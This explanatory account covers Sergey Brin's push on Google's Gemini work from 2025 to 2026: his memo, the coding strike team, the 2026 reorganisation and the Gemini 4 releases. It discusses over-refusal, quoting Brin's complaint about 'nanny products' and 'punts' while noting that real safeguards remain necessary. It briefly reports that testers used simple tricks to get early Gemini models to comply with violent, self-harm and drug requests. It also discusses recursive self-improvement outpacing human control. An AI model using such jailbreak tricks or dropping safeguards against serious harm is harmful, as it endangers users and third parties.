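Brin's only evidence was his own experience, and he did not explain why the best figure was 60 hours rather than 50. His experience is also unusual because, as one of Alphabet's largest shareholders, he gains far more from the company's success than the employees he was addressing, and he can stop working whenever he likes.

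Brin recommended being in the office "at least every weekday", because people working on the same thing communicate much better in person than by video. He also wanted fewer reporting lines that crossed countries, cities or buildings, and he wanted each group to have clear responsibilities and managers and technical leaders who worked together. His recommendation on attendance did not change Google's official policy of at least three days a week in the office, which the company was already enforcing more strictly. According to Fortune, Google told some remote workers early in 2025 to come in three days a week or take a voluntary buyout.

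In December Brin said he still thought people worked better together in person, but only up to a certain scale. A hundred people in one place, he said, didn't need to be in the same place as another hundred.

Brin wrote that the team should not post-train a separate model for a task if a written instruction is enough to make a model do it. He gave LoRA, which adapts a model by training a small set of added parameters, as an example of needless complexity. Ideally, he wanted one recipe and one model, which people could instruct for different uses. He also wrote that every test, data source and dashboard had to work properly, and that internal tools had to be fast. He said nobody should have to wait 20 minutes to run a little Python code on Borg, the system that distributes jobs across Google's data centres.

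Brin wanted researchers to test many ideas on small models and scale up the ones whose advantage grew with model size. He argued that working only on large models leads to minor adjustments, tuning for particular tests and "checkpoint sniping", which means picking whichever copy of the model saved during training happens to score best.

Suppose a team has 20 checkpoints of equal quality, and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of the 20 will on average score about 1.9 points above the true level, and the team would report an improvement that doesn't exist. A gain that keeps growing from small models to larger ones is much less likely to be luck.

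In the last and most contentious item, Brin wrote that Google "can't keep building nanny products" and that its products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds". A punt is a reply in which the model avoids the request. He wanted Google to build capable products and trust its users. The Verge read this as a push to remove Gemini's guardrails, and considered it significant that Brin had attended President Trump's inauguration the month before.

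The problem Brin had in mind was real, since the image generator had refused harmless requests. But he did not distinguish between pointless refusals and safeguards against serious harm. *Gemini* reports that testers of the first Gemini models found simple tricks that could get early versions to comply with requests that promoted violence, self-harm and dangerous substances, and that the developers used these findings to fix later versions. Trusting users is a good policy for most requests, but some users want to do harm, and the memo does not address them. The memo is also not evidence that Google removed any particular safeguard.

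The memo was also unusual because it came from Brin rather than Hassabis, who ran the laboratory. The Verge noted that Brin had no formal role beyond his board seat. He worded much of the memo as recommendations, but given his voting power, employees could hardly treat it as just another colleague's opinion.

### Views on AGI

Google's laboratory had been working towards AGI long before the memo. At I/O in 2024, Hassabis described the goal as a system with "human-level cognitive capabilities", as 9to5Google reported. At I/O in 2025, Brin said that Google fully intended Gemini to be the first AGI. Kantrowitz asked both men whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Brin said before, and Hassabis said just after. This small difference may come from different definitions of AGI as much as from different expectations of progress.

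Some critics reject the race itself. Futurism's coverage of the memo quoted Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's ethical AI team, who in 2023 had asked why anyone needed the biggest model. She argued that the companies pursuing AGI dominate discussion of AI because they are the loudest and have the most money, and so make whatever they build look like a step towards it. Brin has a commercial interest in presenting Gemini as such a step, but he probably believes his argument about self-improving AI, because he made it in an internal memo that was not meant to impress the public.

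At Stanford in December 2025, he was more cautious about the long run. He called the rate of innovation "absolutely amazing" and said anyone who skipped a month of AI news would fall far behind, but he did not know where it would lead. Asked whether society was ready for the speed of change, he mentioned "doom and gloom forecasts here and there" and talked mainly about the benefits. He said AI gives people a decent overview of subjects on which they have no expert to ask, but still makes enough stupid mistakes that they have to supervise it. When he asks it for five ideas, about three are usually junk and two have "some grain of brilliance". He had given much more space to the risks in his 2018 letter to shareholders.

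He also said it was unknown whether intelligence has a ceiling. He asked whether AI could do everything a person can, and what it might do that no person can. He said human intelligence came from hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, "a pretty slow process compared to what's going on with AI".

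## The 2026 push on coding and self-improving AI

### Behind in coding

Google began 2026 in a strong position but lost it within months. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, had outperformed every rival model, and OpenAI had responded by declaring an internal emergency. But Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook Google again, especially in coding. At its developer conference in May 2026, Google presented its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and promised to release it the following month. Google missed that date and another in mid-July, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Cai's Reuters report, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, said internal tests still showed the model trailing its rivals in areas such as coding.

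In the meantime, Google released several smaller Flash models. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Fortune in August that the strongest of them, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

A Google DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the trouble started in the summer of 2025. Google was then preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals worked on coding and agents. An agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as editing a program, running it and fixing whatever fails. Two of Cai's sources added that a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left coding with fewer resources. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve in coding and agents but did not comment on these explanations.

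The neglect is surprising because Brin had told the Gemini team in February 2025 that programming was a model's most important skill. If the engineer is right, Google did not follow Brin's advice that summer, even though he was in the office nearly every day.

### The memo, the coding team and the town hall

Brin tried again in April 2026. The Information first reported in *Google Creates Strike Team to Improve Coding Models* that Google had assembled a special group of researchers and engineers because staff at Google DeepMind thought Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was better than anything built on Gemini. Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, were directly involved, according to Longport's summary of the article, *Anthropic Closes In*.

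The article also quoted a memo in which Brin told the laboratory's staff that, to win "the final sprint", Google had to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and make its models the "primary developers" of its code. Android Authority reported that Google planned to build coding models specifically for internal use. The Verge's *Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic* quoted another line, in which Brin wrote that every Gemini engineer "must be forced to use internal agents for complex, multistep tasks".

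This went further than Brin's 2025 memo, in which he only urged staff to make the most of Google's AI. Forcing engineers to use a weaker tool has an obvious short-term drawback, but it also exposes the tool's failures to the people best placed to fix them, which is probably why Brin thought it worthwhile.

Anthropic said at the time that it wrote almost all of its code with the help of AI. Heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* cited Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, as putting the proportion there at around 50%. The comparison is rough, since the two companies may count differently and Google has far more old code to maintain.

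Brin also spoke to hundreds of employees at a town hall in April and urged Google DeepMind to move faster. Anthropic had just shown a preview of Claude Mythos, a model well ahead of Google's. One person familiar with the meeting described it to Cai. Two people said Brin had spent recent months urging key staff to commit fully to Gemini.

The coding team did not solve the problem quickly. Within months, Google reorganised the temporary team and made it permanent, The Information later reported. Its new task was to change how Google trained its models so that they improved at both coding and other office work, such as creating presentations.

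Brin's larger aim was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems with little or no human work. One of Cai's sources said Brin used the "implicit power" of a co-founder to steer resources towards it. Google declined to answer questions about his involvement.

The evidence from a single anonymous source is thin, but Brin had described much the same priority in public. In June he took questions for nearly half an hour at AGI House, a meeting place for AI entrepreneurs near San Francisco. Yara (2026) published the session in Chinese translation as *谢尔盖·布林现身"开放麦"*. Asked where Google would be in three years, Brin said the Gemini team was rather inward-looking at the moment and spent most of its time using tools to build tools, such as having AI monitor training runs and generate training data.

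### How better coding could speed up AI research

Most of the daily work of AI research involves software. Researchers write programs to prepare data, train a model, test it and compare the results, and they spend a lot of time finding out why a run failed. A model that can do these jobs reliably lets the same staff try more ideas. Coding is also convenient to train, because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests without waiting for a person to judge it.

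However, the time needed to run experiments limits this gain. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 spent on programming and 50 on running experiments. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the project takes 5 + 50 = 55 days, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the programming took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. To speed it up further, AI also has to reduce the time spent on experiments, by making the programs run more efficiently or by choosing which experiments are worth running.

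Self-improvement adds a feedback loop in which each model helps build a better successor, which then helps even more. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to build and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The generations would take 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 months and so on, and the total would never exceed 60 months. In practice, a shortage of chips, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas or some other limit would break the pattern. Google was already short of chips in 2026, and better code makes up for only some of that shortage.

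In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the automation of AI research. They wrote that nobody can predict exactly how much automation would speed up progress, but that there was a real risk of AI advancing faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace the work, and noted that competition discourages any one company from slowing down alone. Brin's April memo illustrates that pressure, since he argued for urgency on the grounds that Google was losing.

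### The reorganisation of 5 August 2026

On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and becoming its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on the laboratory's major decisions.

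Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, the original technical leads of Gemini, left on the same day. They founded a company, Discovery Loop, with Sanjay Ghemawat, another of Google's most senior engineers, and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain. Google invested in it and agreed to supply its computing power. A spokesperson said these departures were unrelated to the leadership change, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*.

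The official explanations were positive. In memos quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote that Google had to work faster and stay focused on the frontier of AI. Kavukcuoglu promised "absolute intention and velocity". Alphabet's shares fell by 4 to 5% on the news.

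Brin does not appear in these accounts of the announcement. The claim that he influenced the outcome comes from one unnamed person, who told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing. That is plausible, since Brin had said in June that he spent a lot of time with Kavukcuoglu. But his backing would not mean that he arranged the promotion, and none of the reports describes him making the decision.

Much of the power had already moved before August. Hassabis had handed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting the project in 2023, two of Cai's sources said. In 2025 Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu a second post as Google's chief AI architect, and Kavukcuoglu moved from London to the headquarters in Mountain View, California. By August he had been overseeing development of the models for more than a year, according to five sources.

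### Urgency or commercial control

Brin's supporters can argue that he brought needed urgency to a slow organisation. Four of Cai's sources said that bureaucracy made Google release models more slowly than its rivals. The engineer who described the neglect of coding told Nolan that Brin was "incredibly hands-on", and said he had never seen Hassabis walk around the part of the office where people worked on Gemini. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office, where he was based, and regularly visited Mountain View.

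Brin told the audience at AGI House that outsiders exaggerated his part in Gemini's progress. According to Yara's account, he described himself as something of a disrupter who asks Kavukcuoglu and the team whether they are really working on a problem and reminds them of neglected priorities and ideas. He admitted that this sometimes upsets the team's rhythm. He credited Kavukcuoglu with organising the groups and delivering the results.

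The same engineer had long been working 60-hour weeks, the figure Brin recommended in 2025, and said that people burn out when every week is an emergency. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, whom Brin had helped bring back to Google, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Employees gave several reasons for such departures, including frustration at being behind and the chance to own shares in rival companies before they went public, so pressure from Brin was at most one cause among several.

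Critics thought the reorganisation put a research laboratory under the control of a company in a hurry to make money. Kavukcuoglu did not inherit the title of chief executive, which some employees took as a sign that the laboratory now mattered less within Google. On 6 August, he and Hassabis told staff that several non-technical teams would move from the laboratory into Google's corporate structure. Some of the departing leaders had given their staff unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini, and Google did not immediately say what would happen to those projects.

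The change also had a commercial side. Reuters had reported in 2025 that Hassabis resisted some efforts that might have earned Alphabet new revenue, although his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. Kavukcuoglu was already the laboratory's main contact with Google Cloud, which rents computing power and AI models to other companies. Senior managers at Google Cloud expected his promotion to ease their disputes with the laboratory over scarce AI chips. Staff were also uneasy about who would use their work. In April Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and more than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider.

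Google disputed this interpretation. Its spokesperson told Nolan that power was not shifting to Mountain View and that the laboratory would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. At the meeting on 6 August, the leaders said day-to-day work would stay the same.

The evidence that commercial control grew is stronger than the evidence that Brin caused it. The new reporting line and the transfer of teams are concrete changes, and they fit a trend that began well before 2026. The two explanations are compatible, since closer control by headquarters is one way for a company to move faster. The departures of Dean and Vinyals fit neither explanation neatly. Dean said that leaving a public company gave him room to make decisions that might not suit its financial interests. But *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of Discovery Loop's aims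 is to automate machine learning research, which is close to what Brin wanted Google to do.

### The desk in the kitchen

In September several outlets reported that Brin was working every day beside the Gemini researchers. The reports all trace to one Business Insider article, based on interviews with eight current and former employees. *Fundador do Google retorna à empresa para tentar "salvar" o Gemini* (Fischer, 2026) summarised that article for the Brazilian site Canaltech.

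Brin's desk was in a former staff kitchen in Gradient Canopy, a Google building in Mountain View. Kavukcuoglu and other important members of the Gemini team also had desks there, and Google had placed the coding teams nearby. The employees said that from there Brin took a direct part in technical and strategic decisions, although he held no executive post.

Job titles do not fully show Brin's influence. He and Page control most of Alphabet's votes, and he saw the head of the laboratory daily and sat near the teams whose work he considered most important.

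### Gemini 4

Google released no model above the Flash class for more than seven months. On 30 September, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first model of the new generation, although Gemini 3.5 Pro had still not been released.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a score of 53 on an index that combines several tests of ability. The score equalled that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was 23 points above that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous large model. *Gemini 4 Argon* concluded that Google was again one of the top three laboratories. Argon used more than twice as much text as Astra to complete a task, so it cost less at launch only because of a temporary discount. Google opened the model to the public on 13 October.

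Three more models followed in November. Gemini 4 Carbon was meant for complex projects and research, Hydrogen was for everyday coding, and Neon could work with files such as spreadsheets and PDFs. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) describes benchmarks in which Carbon narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Neon was the strongest of the four. On 18 November it ranked third on the index with a score of 61, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The same company's test of coding agents shows how much had changed since April:

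| Model | Coding agent score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 | $15.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $12.61 |

A one-point difference means little, but Google had caught up with Anthropic on this test, at about half the price or less. It had therefore closed the gap Brin complained about in his memo, though it remained slightly behind in overall ability.

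Google also reported that its engineers submitted over 35% more agent-written code when they used Argon, and had to withdraw faulty changes almost a third less often (*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The increase in code may partly reflect pressure on staff to use agents, and the drop in withdrawn changes is better evidence that the code improved. Argon also helped make Gemma 4 E2B, one of Google's small open models, run 2.85 times as fast. This is a modest example of AI improving AI, but it falls well short of recursive self-improvement because people still chose the task.

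The timing suggests the August reorganisation had little to do with the recovery. Google said it had already begun training Gemini 4 by then, and Argon appeared only eight weeks later. The coding work that began in April, which Brin pushed for and took part in, is a more likely cause. But hundreds of other people worked on the models, and Google has not published an account of his contribution.

### Remarks on AGI, and the calls to slow down

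Brin's fullest public remarks of 2026 on AGI also come from the June session. He said he tended to think of AGI as AI that can improve itself, but that another definition, AI that can do anything a person can, was perhaps more correct. Yara quotes him as saying that these are two different things.

The difference matters for Google's priorities. A system that writes code and designs experiments might meet the first definition without handling a physical object. Brin said the second requires an AI to understand the physical world and predict how its actions would change it. This takes "world models", which learn such predictions largely from video. Hassabis has long been interested in these models, and the entrepreneur Dan Shipper, an outside observer, thought Hassabis put them ahead of the coding work Google needed to compete. Brin's emphasis was different, but he agreed that world models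 would be essential for AI that could do everything people do.

Brin guessed that something close to the Transformer could lead to AGI, though not the exact version in the 2017 paper, which researchers had already changed in many details. He also said that the people who build Gemini do not fully know what it can do, because users keep making simple requests that nobody expected to work. He presented this as a practical problem of keeping up with the models. Asked what would be left for humans, he pointed out that people still play chess and that human Go players have improved since computers mastered the game.

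In March 2026 President Trump appointed Brin to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts who advise the White House. As a member, Brin can formally advise on AI policy but has no power to make it. On 8 October he received the National Medal of Science, along with Elon Musk and the chip company heads Jensen Huang and Lisa Su, as PBS News reported in *Trump awards Elon Musk the National Medal of Science* (2026).

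*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four largest AI laboratories endorsed slower development, even if it reduced growth. Hassabis supported the slower pace. No public statement by Brin on it, or on AI safety in general in 2026, has been found.
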